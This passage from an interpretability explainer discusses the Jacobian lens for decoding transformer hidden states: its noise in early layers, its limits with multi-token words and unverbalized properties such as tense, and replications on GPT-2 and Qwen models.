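$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h),\,h\big)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

where $f$ stands for the later layers and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $h$. Neither condition holds exactly in a transformer, where the late state also depends on other tokens.

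Ignoring thresholds helps the Jacobian lens show intermediate steps, but it could also make the lens miss an answer. If a layer stores the chosen option's position in a list and a later layer uses a threshold to look up the letter, the average derivative of the letter with respect to the position may be close to zero. A probe could then decode the choice even though the Jacobian lens showed no letter.

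### Noise in the first third

Before about layer 38, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in Sonnet 4.5, and its token directions occupy only a small part of the available space. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack content the model could put into words or hold such content in a form the lens can't read.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), which analyzes Qwen3-8B, offers an explanation based on the lens itself. A single matrix cannot reproduce the curvature of the layers it replaces. The average Jacobian may also differ from the best possible matrix, because the states are not normally distributed. Both errors grow with the layer's distance from the output, so they should be worst in the early layers.

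Other evidence also suggests a change near layer 38. In sentences that mention a country, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the model's internal state moved smoothly between the two countries as the blend changed. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. They measured this along the line between the two unblended states, so the result does not depend on the lens. It supports a real transition at that depth, but an earlier layer could still encode an answer in a different form.

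The Jacobian lens is noisy in the first layers of some models, but not all. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested both lenses on image patches that an adapter had converted into vectors for a language model. It measured how often "dog" outscored "cat" on patches showing a dog, then subtracted how often it did so on patches showing a cat, to remove any fixed preference for one of the words.

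The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer on, while the logit lens was weak and unstable until around layer 50. The test used only twelve images, and an adapter's output may differ from the states that text produces. On three Qwen models (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters), the Jacobian lens was weak, and the logit lens separated the animals better in late layers.

A modified version called the R-lens is meant to improve the early readouts by calculating derivatives differently. Qwen and many other models use an activation function that multiplies its input $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$. The R-lens treats both this factor and the divisor in the normalization as constants when taking the derivative. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a Hugging Face page that distributes such lenses, describes these changes and reports cleaner readouts in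 early layers.

### Properties without words

Even a perfect average Jacobian would give a list of single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the Jacobian lens shows only "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Similarly, "photosynthesis" appears as "phot".

Most of what the model represents about a concept also lies outside the directions for a short list of words. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to talk about a concept, recorded its state just before the reply, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They then approximated this vector with a sum of 16 Jacobian lens vectors, which accounted for a median of only 6–7% of its variance.

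The 6–7% describes what a short list of tokens can capture, and people usually read only a short list when they use a lens. The complete list of token scores may contain much more, because there are more lens vectors than dimensions and together they can span the whole residual stream.

This small part had most of the effect on what the model reported. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item and then name it, swapping the part made of lens vectors put the new item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. When they swapped the hidden step in two-step questions, the lens part changed the answer 61% of the time and the remainder 28%. The rate for the remainder fell to 6% when they stopped the swap from affecting the lens directions in later layers.

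The remainder can still hold information that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues built a linear probe for past tense from the difference between average states for past-tense and present-tense sentences, then removed the probe's component along the lens vectors. A past-tense sentence still moved the probe's reading by six standard deviations, but "past" ranked far down the Jacobian lens's list. In a separate test, the model continued a past-tense passage correctly while "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. The word did appear when the passage followed a question about when the events took place.

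Sonnet 4.5 could also continue a passage and break its lines at about the right width while no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

A lens that ranks vocabulary tokens mainly shows which words a hidden state makes the model likely to output. A model uses the tense of a story to choose the next verb, but this doesn't make it likely to output the word "past". The lens can therefore miss a property that the model encodes and uses, even if it corrects well for differences between layers. A probe can detect such a property because the experimenter chooses what its labels mean.

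The answer to a question is an easier target because the model will normally output it. But an early layer may still hold the answer in another form, such as an option's position in a list.

A word in the readout may also reflect a concept the model is representing rather than a property of the input text. When the prompt told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens's ranking, but the output of a probe for real Python code barely changed.

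### Replications on GPT-2 and Qwen

An independent test on GPT-2 Small found no advantage for the Jacobian lens. Across 60 new prompts, it ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. The token's median rank under the Jacobian lens was in the thousands in early layers, while its median rank under the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens did better at only one of 23 layers, by a negligible margin.

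These results are less surprising given that Gurnee and colleagues also found their lens worst at predicting the next token, and that GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on each of the next five tokens, where it should have had an advantage because it averages over effects on later tokens. In GPT-2 Small the gap was 8 to 9 nats, which corresponds to probabilities thousands of times lower.

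Too little data probably doesn't explain the corrected lens's poor result. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 hardly changed it, and ten were enough for the corrected lens to beat the others in Sonnet 4.5. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens still did far better. The test did not measure how well the lens finds hidden intermediate concepts, so it doesn't contradict the main comparison in Sonnet 4.5, but it shows that an average-derivative correction can make a readout much worse at predicting upcoming text.

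Nanda and two colleagues had more success with Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to calculate the average. They wrote new versions of the six prompt sets, with these results:

| Prompt set | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | replicated |
| Typing errors | replicated |
| Association | low scores, but related words ranked well |
| Multi-step facts | weak, and swapping the answer worked better |
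| Poetry | failed |
| Arithmetic | failed |

Nanda counts association as a success because the test accepted only one word when several would have been reasonable. The failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

The result on multi-step facts is harder to interpret. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities, swapping France for China also partly swaps Paris for Beijing. The answer could then change even if the model doesn't use the country as an intermediate step. Nanda suspects the Qwen questions were too easy and contained many such pairs.
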